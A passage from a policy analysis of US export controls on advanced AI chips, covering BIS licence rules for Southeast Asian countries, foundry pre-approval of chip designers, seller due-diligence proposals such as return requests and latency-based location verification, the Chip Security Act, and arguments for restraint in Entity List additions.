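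BIS went further in the introduction to its November 2026 rule, saying that the words "for an entity" have always covered purchases on behalf of a company with a Chinese parent, and not just deliveries to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes two of BIS's examples, one in which the Chinese company buys the chips directly or indirectly and one in which it remotely uses more than half the computing power in the data centre that receives them. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement. The law firm puts "clarification" in quotation marks, and companies that had read the rule more narrowly will probably object that BIS is changing its meaning after the fact.

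On BIS's reading, a Malaysian company that buys for a Chinese customer needs a licence no matter who owns it, so using nominees, relatives or successor firms no longer puts a sale outside the rule. But the rule then depends on the real customer's identity, which intermediaries exist to hide. A seller can look up a buyer's parent company when the buyer opens an account, but it may never learn whom the buyer is serving.

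A network can also avoid having a Chinese parent company. The rule depends on there being one, so it may not cover a Singapore-based company that a Chinese businessperson owns personally. Minority stakes are also a grey area. Holland & Knight notes that BIS seems to read "ultimate parent" broadly in the new data centre controls, so sellers have to consider control as well as ownership. If BIS applied that reading everywhere, a Chinese company with a 40 percent stake and the power to appoint the directors could count as the parent.

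### Licences for the countries in between

A licence requirement based on destination does not depend on who the buyer is, so it covers every intermediary that takes delivery in the country. Before November 2026, BIS required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, including China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Most of Southeast Asia's main data centre markets were not on that list. Supermicro and Megaspeed, the two largest cases in Epoch AI's table, sold to or operated through companies in the region.

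The same interim final rule contains both the requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and the limits on remote access to chips. This is easy to miss because the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only remote access.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the five-country licence requirement depends on the chips and the destination, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It covers sales within each country as well as shipments to it. A Malaysian reseller that receives servers under a licence needs another licence to sell them to a second Malaysian company. BIS can add countries, and governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter export controls. Holland & Knight describes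 a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among companies that BIS has approved in advance are exempt.

The main advantage of destination licences for BIS is that a company cannot buy chips until officials have approved the sale. Under the Entity List, an unknown company can buy them until officials have built a case against it. Officials may know no more about the buyer under a licence rule, but they have time to ask before any chips are sold.

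EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork looked valid because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. If a licence were required, a smuggler could still lie on the application, but BIS would have a name and address to check before the goods shipped.

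A licensing system depends on how well each application is checked. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS will review applications case by case and consider how well the destination country enforces export controls. It has to do this for every buyer in five countries, honest or suspicious. A licence also does not show where the chips are a month later. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors counted dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. Willy Sun, the outside broker in that case, agreed to plead guilty to four counts in an agreement dated 12 November 2026, while the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

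The largest gap is probably the exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent. To use it, the seller must report the sale by the first business day of the next month, giving the parties, their ultimate parents, the product and the quantity. A sale on 2 December would not have to be reported until January, and the servers could have been shipped elsewhere by then.

The exemption makes sense for large American cloud companies, which run data centres across Southeast Asia and are unlikely to risk their chip supply. But it depends on where a buyer has its headquarters, and a new shell company in Florida has American headquarters too. In a Tampa case that EconoTimes describes, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor acted as the buyer for chips bound for China although it had never completed a property deal. Janford was buying in the United States, so the exemption played no part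 in the case, but the case illustrates why an American address is weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate.

Networks can also change the route. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan, which is not one of the five countries, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, of which 74 allegedly entered China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made this harder by requiring licences worldwide, but according to WilmerHale, it also let companies receive more than twice the new remote-access threshold without a licence, as a low-volume order. That is more than 1,500 H100s, so a network might have split a large purchase among several new companies. The November rule abolished that exception along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

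The five-country requirement is on firmer legal ground than the remote-access controls in the same rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for everything in the rule. Requiring a licence to ship a physical product to Malaysia is a much more ordinary use of BIS's powers. If a court struck down the remote-access controls, the five-country requirement might well survive.

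The table shows how each rule would apply to some companies a network might form, assuming that the Affiliates Rule is in force and that each company is trying to buy H100s.

| New company | Affiliates Rule | Headquarters rule | Destination licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese company | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
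| Malaysian company with a 40 percent listed Chinese shareholder | Red flag for the seller | Depends on what counts as a parent | Licence needed |
| Malaysian company with a nominee hiding a listed Chinese owner | Licence needed, but the seller may not know | Licence needed, but the seller may not know | Licence needed |
| Malaysian company that a listed person's relative genuinely owns | No licence needed | No licence needed unless it buys for a Chinese company | Licence needed |
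| Taiwanese successor firm with all-new shareholders | No licence needed | No licence needed unless it buys for a Chinese company | No licence needed |
| American shell company taking delivery in Malaysia | No licence needed | No licence needed unless it has a Chinese parent or buys for a Chinese company | Monthly report only |

The destination licence works best in Malaysia because it ignores ownership, which networks can easily change. It does not help in the last two rows, where the other two rules help only if somebody discovers the real customer. The rules therefore work better together than any one alone, but a company with unrestricted owners in an unrestricted country still gets through.

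### Approving chip designers in advance

Diversion can also start before a chip is made. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, relies on the designer to say what the chip can do. If a Chinese company sets up a shell company to place the order and understates the chip's performance, the foundry may unknowingly make a restricted AI processor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained in January why its earlier approach had not worked. It had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the legal limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes barred foundries from examining the design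 files, and a chip's performance can be hard to judge from those files anyway. BIS said it had seen "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

BIS reversed the burden of proof with a rule that, since 31 January 2025, has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI processors that need a licence for any destination. The presumption mostly depends on how advanced the manufacturing process is, which the foundry knows because it runs the process.

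There were three main ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could be on the End-User Review Committee's list of approved designers. An approved packaging company could vouch for the finished chip. Or the designer could be "authorised", which meant it had its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, newly authorised designers have also had to apply for approval, and their authorised status ends 180 days after they apply.

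Here, the committee that decides which companies to block instead decides which to trust, and companies it doesn't know are restricted by default. A Chinese company gains nothing by forming a design firm in Singapore under a new name, because the foundry must still presume that the chip needs a licence. The November 2026 rule closed off further options for designers in countries of concern and the five new licence countries, and National Law Review notes that foundries must check the location of both the designer and its ultimate parent. In most such cases the designer must now be approved or authorised.

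A well-disguised designer in an allied country could still get past the rules. If its nominee owners passed the foundry's checks, it could apply for approval and use its temporary authorised status for up to 180 days, probably long enough for at least one production run. But the network would need a finished design, which costs far more than registering a company, and would have to send BIS information about the order.

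The scheme also restricts companies that nobody suspects of diversion. Designers based outside Taiwan and the allied country groups cannot become authorised. Holland & Knight singles out Israeli chip designers, who face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Approval in advance suits foundries because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and each one deals directly with its customers. Finished servers pass through many distributors and resellers, so a similar scheme for server buyers would have to assess far more companies, and chips could leave the approved chain at more points. The United States used to let data centre operators vetted by BIS receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The November rule abolished that programme, though a more general one for trusted buyers remains. Outside the United Arab Emirates arrangement, suppliers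 to a foreign data centre in the five countries now have to apply for licences case by case.

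## The case for making sellers verify buyers and locations

A company with unrestricted owners in an unrestricted country can buy AI chips without a licence, and the seller usually learns its name and address before any government agency hears of it. Some researchers therefore want sellers to do more checks, both before the sale and after the chips arrive. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has made this case with several co-authors, including Tim Fist and Bruna Avellar.

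*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that the most practical measures are ones that private companies can carry out alongside BIS, partly because BIS has the staff to check only a few exports itself.

### What the law already expects

US export rules do not require sellers to investigate every customer. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lets exporters rely on what a buyer says unless there is a "red flag", an abnormal circumstance suggesting that the goods may be going to the wrong place or person. The seller must then ask about it. If the answers do not explain it, the seller should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS, for example by applying for a licence. A seller who goes ahead anyway may be found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

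In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts. The export rules have used this test since 1996. As NYU explains, American law against foreign bribery has used it since 1988 to cover companies that pay bribes through agents. Deliberate ignorance is no defence. If managers tell sales staff not to discuss where the goods are going, BIS calls it "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge.

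BIS can fine an exporter for shipping without a required licence, regardless of what the exporter knew. Knowledge matters most when the stated destination needs no licence, as with Malaysia before November 2026, because the seller's paperwork then looks correct. Under the U.S. Code, the civil fine for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The criminal penalty is up to 20 years in prison, but only for someone who acted "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. BIS can therefore penalise a careless seller whom prosecutors could not convict.

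NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a case in which a maker of chip-design software pleaded guilty in July 2025 over exports to China, as part of a $140 million resolution. BIS based its part of the settlement on both what the company actually knew and what it had reason to know.

Some of the red flags are basic, such as a customer with little business background or a freight company named as the final destination. Two others deal with companies that replace listed ones. A seller should look harder at a new customer if its senior managers overlap with those of a listed company, or if it wants something designed for a customer that BIS has since listed. These two flags would probably apply to a successor firm like Nettrix from its first order.

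In May 2025, BIS added warning signs specific to AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. They include customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, who barely exist online, or who will not disclose where their parent company is based. They also include data centres that cannot confirm they have the power, cooling and space to run the machines. BIS also recommends checking when a new customer was incorporated, and visiting the data centre or sending an independent auditor.

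Megaspeed, formed in 2023, would have failed the incorporation check, but so would many honest AI cloud companies that started during the boom. A recent date can prompt more questions, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself. The May 2025 steps are also recommendations, so skipping them does not in itself break the law. The November 2026 licence requirement goes further for the five countries it covers, because applicants have to collect documents about the transaction.

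### Responsibility after a resale

Under the current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells the chips, unless they knew that company intended to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market with a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, and many small resellers around the world. A manufacturer that checks its distributor and finds nothing suspicious has met the legal standard, even if a shell company buys the servers two sales later.

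The ban on self-blinding stops a company from cutting off information that would normally reach it, but does not make the company look for information about its customers' customers. A manufacturer that asked more questions would be more likely to find red flags, which it would then have to act on.

Foreign resellers remain liable because US export law applies to the goods wherever they go. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an indictment, and usually an extradition, to put anyone on trial. Investigators may also need company records or a site visit abroad, which is difficult without the local government's help. A small reseller with no assets in the United States has little reason to fear a fine. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are mainly useful for catching American companies that sell directly to barred customers.

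### Two orders with false customers

Two prosecutions show the importance of contacting the supposed end user. In one, prosecutors allege that a front company in California named a Singapore firm, Metacarbon, as the end user of its chips. Metacarbon was not at its stated address. A visit would probably have exposed this, but the seller's customer was in California, where a sale needs no licence. A seller focused on that customer could easily have treated the Singapore address as a formality.

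The other case is the attempted $170 million order for 750 servers. Nvidia staff learned that the supposed Thai customer knew nothing about it, and the order did not go ahead, without any agency having to put anyone on a restricted-party list first.

Contacting the named customer takes little effort and works well when smugglers use a real company's name without its knowledge, provided the seller finds the contact details independently. It fails when the end user is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. Checking the site is a better test of a complicit end user. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 750 similar machines would need roughly 7.5 megawatts before cooling, and few companies can fake that much spare power.

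One stopped order is weak evidence of how often these checks work. A $170 million sale gets more attention than a sale of ten servers, and the public does not hear about orders that passed a check and were then diverted without anyone noticing.

### Stronger customer checks and outside auditors

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ten checks that they think BIS could introduce within about a year. A "high" rating means the check is hard to evade for state-linked buyers, commercial buyers using shell companies, and brokers set up to divert chips. A sophisticated actor could get around a "medium" check, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" check on its own. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than on tests. Six of the ten checks are most relevant to intermediaries.

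| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Stronger know-your-customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of know-your-customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
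| Location from signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

Sellers already collect basic information about their customers. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would also have them identify the address where the chips will run, the buyer's directors, and its beneficial owners (the people or companies that ultimately control it). The seller would then screen the names against the restricted-party lists, probably with commercial software that searches company records for hidden links, and send BIS a signed form confirming that it had resolved any red flags.

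The software can only flag connections that appear in its data, so it would miss a nominee owner with no public connection to the real buyer. The check also happens once, before export, so it cannot show what the buyer does later.

Auditors would then confirm that sellers had done these checks properly. BIS does not currently accredit auditors for this work, but Onni Aarne and Grunewald proposed such a system in March 2026 to expand enforcement without a matching increase in government staff. Under Avellar and Grunewald's version, sellers would report any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year, and BIS would check these reports against licences and shipping records to find missing reports.

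That comparison would help when a seller does not report a customer, but it would be less useful when a buyer splits its orders among several new companies, each below the threshold. Auditors that sellers choose and pay also have a reason to be lenient, as do the local sales staff who often do Nvidia's checks now, so BIS would need to withdraw accreditation from auditors who miss obvious problems.

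Audits may also fail when people at the seller are helping the buyer. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would address this by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any fines that result from their information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

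### Asking for chips back

Random return requests would test whether a buyer still has its chips. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners, pick some at random, and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chips and send them back. A missing or late chip would trigger an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald take the idea partly from earlier work by Fist and Grunewald.

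A small random sample can detect large-scale diversion. If a company has diverted 20 percent of its chips and BIS asks for ten at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the company has diverted all of them, one request is enough. The burden on an honest data centre looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, so ten requests in a year would roughly double the usual number of replacements.

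The deadline doesn't rule out smuggling, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours and someone could bring a chip back within two days. But an intermediary would first have to persuade its Chinese customer to pull a particular chip out of a working server, which should be hard once the chips have been sold on. Forgery is probably a bigger problem, since a smuggler could put the right serial number on a different chip. Embassy staff would need training and equipment to catch that.

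The registry would be the most expensive part. It would need to cover resales abroad, and some foreign sellers and governments may not cooperate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting it in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Locating a chip from signal delay

The most discussed proposal uses the speed of light to check a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a unique secret key. The signature matters because the chip's owner may have a strong motive to give a false location, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* stresses.

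Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Using several landmark servers can narrow the area further. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

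The weakness is the time limit. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a verifier has to accept fairly slow replies to avoid accusing honest owners. A smuggler with a fast private line can use that allowance to hide a chip's true location. If honest replies take between 5 and 15 milliseconds, the verifier has to accept 15. A smuggler whose replies would otherwise take 5 could then run the chip 1,000 kilometres farther away, at 100 kilometres for each of the 10 spare milliseconds.

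*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing the allowance by building a 5G radio into the chip's package and having it answer through a cell tower at the approved site. In simulations, the gap between the fastest and slowest accepted replies was 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G and 2.6 milliseconds on a low-delay version, which rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. The simulated cell had no other traffic. Chips already in use don't have the radio.

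Using existing chips is much cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price in the Lui indictment, $12.5 million would buy about 44 servers. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Dorsey (2026) also supports the method in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

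Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating seems fair for ordinary brokers but generous for state-linked buyers. They acknowledge that someone could fake a location with private fibre or by taking over a landmark, and a government could do either. The method would also be much less reliable in Taiwan than in Malaysia, because Taiwan is only about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the narrowest point, a difference of little more than 1 millisecond in signal delay.

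A diverted chip may also never respond to a location check. The check works only when the chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track a server through a warehouse or an airport. A smuggler can keep a chip offline, but legally held chips also stop responding when they break or sit in storage. Officials would need a rule that a missed response triggers a further step, such as a return request or an inspection. Even a perfect location check would not detect restricted users who rent the chips remotely.

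Nvidia has already built a location-verification tool. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which now covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, specify which chips the rule covers, or explain what happens to a company that refuses. The signed replies reportedly work only on Blackwell and newer chips, although Avellar and Grunewald say researchers have demonstrated a basic version on the H100.

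According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the data centre's operator installs the reporting software and can remove it. Nvidia's requirement would therefore be most useful if the company stopped supplying customers whose chips disappeared from the system. Some sellers would accept the extra work. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approved for chips.

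Nvidia objected to remote shut-off in August 2025, saying that "kill switches" would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Location checks do not need a kill switch, but without one they can only provide evidence of where a chip is. Rajaraman and colleagues' design would stop a chip from computing until it passes the next check, which is much closer to what Nvidia opposes.

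### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these measures. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Under the committee's text, Commerce would have a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to, or moved within, foreign countries.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is looser than the location-tracking mandate that news reports often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that on-site audits or inventories would also count, and that Commerce chooses among the options. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee left out any requirement for location tracking or remote shut-off, let existing security practices qualify, and allowed Commerce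 to waive some rules. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow servers for the day, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. Commerce could require this when it writes the rules.

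The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's November announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

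Support grew that month after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) identifies her as a former Megaspeed executive. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the final text was not yet public when Eastland wrote. If the bill keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027.

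### Checks that do not wait for a listing

Contacting the named end user, checking its power supply and visiting its premises work even when no agency has heard of the company. For the sales they cover, these checks do the most to reduce reliance on fast listing. Software that screens ownership depends more on fast listing because it largely looks for links to parties already on a list. If BIS is slow to list a Chinese buyer, the software may not flag that buyer's new subsidiary unless it also checks where the parent is based.

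Return requests and location checks can't stop the first shipment from being diverted, but they could stop later ones. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware over several years. If chips from an early delivery had failed a location check, Nvidia could have stopped selling to the company then, even if it was not on a restricted-party list.

Other sellers would not know about the failed check, so BIS would still need to list the buyer to warn them. Better location checks would give BIS evidence earlier, but it would lose much of that advantage if it took months to publish a listing after the committee vote.

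## The case for restraint in listing

Officials may have reasons not to list an intermediary even when they have good evidence against it. Trade negotiators, chip sellers, lawyers for listed firms and governments in Southeast Asia all point to drawbacks that advocates of faster listing tend to play down. The Trump administration has also licensed some chip sales to China, which might shrink the illegal market without any listings.

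### What a listing costs in trade talks

The truce that put the Affiliates Rule on hold dates from a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earths in direct exchange. That suspension also ends on 10 January 2027.

American officials had bargained with chip controls before. When the administration agreed in July 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 for China, Tobin Marcus of the research firm Wolfe Research said senior officials were describing the licences as "explicitly traded" for Chinese concessions, according to Mint's *Nvidia's Huang Wins China Reprieve in Rare Trade War Reversal*.

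China refines 91 percent of the world's rare earths and makes 94 percent of the magnets that use them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). If Beijing answered a listing by cutting off magnets, American manufacturers could lose far more than BIS gained by blocking one reseller for a few weeks. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), a Reuters analysis, reports that fear of such retaliation has influenced the debate in Washington. On this view, Commerce was right to hold back more than 100 names during the pause in additions.

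The argument is much stronger for DeepSeek or CXMT than for a reseller in Southeast Asia. The day after BIS listed Megaspeed, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This one episode proves little, since Beijing may have decided on the extension at the Trump–Xi summit the week before. But Scott Bessent, who announced the truce's extension, evidently did not think the truce ruled out listing Megaspeed. He also said that the Treasury had supported the listing, according to VOA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports*.

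Waiting may not make a listing less disruptive to diplomacy either. The truce now runs only until January, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. With a summit or a deadline always close, negotiators will rarely find a good time for a listing.

Asked about the pause, BIS said it has many policy and enforcement tools, which suggests a compromise in which officials act without publishing names. A private letter to a seller would attract less attention in Beijing than a public notice. But the pause also weakens those letters, and the broader tools attract attention too. A UBS analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker said Beijing was warning of countermeasures over the new limits on overseas data centres.

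### Nvidia and the start-up customer

Nvidia objects to treating new foreign customers as suspects. In the Supermicro case, about $2.5 billion of AI servers sold to OBON, a Bangkok company, allegedly went straight to buyers in China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it needed. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible, because $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers at the price in the Lui indictment, and at 10 kilowatts each they would draw 89 megawatts before cooling.

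An Nvidia spokesperson said that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia argues that start-ups can use its servers to raise money and secure data-centre space, so an honest company may order chips before it has anywhere to put them. If BIS listed such a company for lacking a building, it would cut off the chips just as the company was trying to borrow against them.

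Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues more broadly that extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American suppliers from the world market. It cites a warning that countries facing burdensome licences would eventually buy Chinese chips instead.

Nvidia's critics answer that OBON's plan was easy to question. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of operating AI data centres, so a single start-up adding 100 would have been big news. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg he never got "a straight answer" on how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving Chinese customers. Nvidia has a fair objection to listing a company merely because it has no data centre yet, but a seller can still ask who the landlord and the lender are before it ships.

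Nvidia also argues that smuggling has little point because Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers no longer need Nvidia's hardware. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* recounts that in November 2025 Huang called smuggling "incredibly hard to do". If Nvidia were right, a longer list would burden honest sellers for almost no gain.

Huang has since given up part of this argument. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He traced the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This complicates Nvidia's case against listing, because a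 public list can warn small resellers that Nvidia never deals with.

The claim about Huawei is weak too. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in December 2025 that Huawei's reported gains came from a chip it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Chinese demand for Nvidia chips also seems strong. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors.

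### Getting off the list

Removal from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, so a single agency can keep a firm on it indefinitely. At the start of Trump's first term, the export control lawyer Doug Jacobson asked senior aides to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to remove a Singaporean client from the list. Jacobson told The Wire China that the company was "in limbo" and was having trouble buying American products.

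The case predates the chip controls, and the account comes from the company's lawyer. It is still a useful example because Jacobson took the matter to political appointees, which would be much harder for a small reseller without a Washington lawyer.

A listing can also deprive a company of more than its American supplies. After the November 2026 listings, Malaysia promised to tell data-centre operators not to host the listed firms, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. A cloud company that lost its premises might fail before it could ask to be removed from the list.

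Malaysia also said that only two of the three companies the United States had called Malaysian were Malaysian. If that is correct, US officials got a basic fact wrong in a case they had been investigating since 2024. They would presumably make more mistakes if they had to list companies within weeks of finding them.

Advocates of faster listing can answer that suspected companies often have a chance to clear themselves. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told House investigators that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence of smuggling, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). But Huang also told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that if Megaspeed was diverting chips,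 sophisticated enough methods could have hidden it from Nvidia's checks.

It is also unclear how thoroughly Nvidia checked the company. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang did not know or could not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done.

BIS could reduce the unfairness without waiting longer to list. For example, it could list a new intermediary for 180 days and let the entry lapse unless the committee voted to renew it, much as temporary denial orders do now. An honest firm would still lose six months of business, but it would not need every agency's vote to get off the list. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often BIS lists the wrong company and how much hardware it would otherwise fail to stop.

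### What Singapore and Malaysia want

Singapore offers to help with American checks, but its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November 2026 that it was "not here to implement or enforce" other countries' export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. He promised "clear and firm action" against firms that use Singapore to get around those controls.

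Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest went straight to other countries. Singapore can only check chips that are in the country, so a Singaporean intermediary can buy and sell servers that no Singaporean inspector could ever visit. The government's offer to facilitate US checks is therefore a limited substitute for listing the intermediary.

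Singapore also complains that cooperation has been one-sided. The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Supermicro. Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang, since February 2025. It gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information and barred her from returning. If the two governments had shared more evidence, they might have settled the facts sooner, although American investigators may have had reasons to keep theirs secret.

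Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that the government had received no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, asking for names and shipping manifests, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, so a reputation for smuggling and a broad American crackdown could both be expensive. The bank CIMB estimates that the new US curbs would, in the worst case, take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027. Johari nevertheless told data centres to comply with the curbs.

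Waiting for manifests is a problem because smugglers falsify them. Malaysian officials may also have had some evidence already, since one of them allegedly received the email in the Lui case about servers going on to China. That shipment passed through freight companies rather than data-centre tenants, so it does not directly contradict the minister, but the case suggests that information reaching one part of a government may not reach the people who could act on it.

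### Legal sales as a substitute for smuggling

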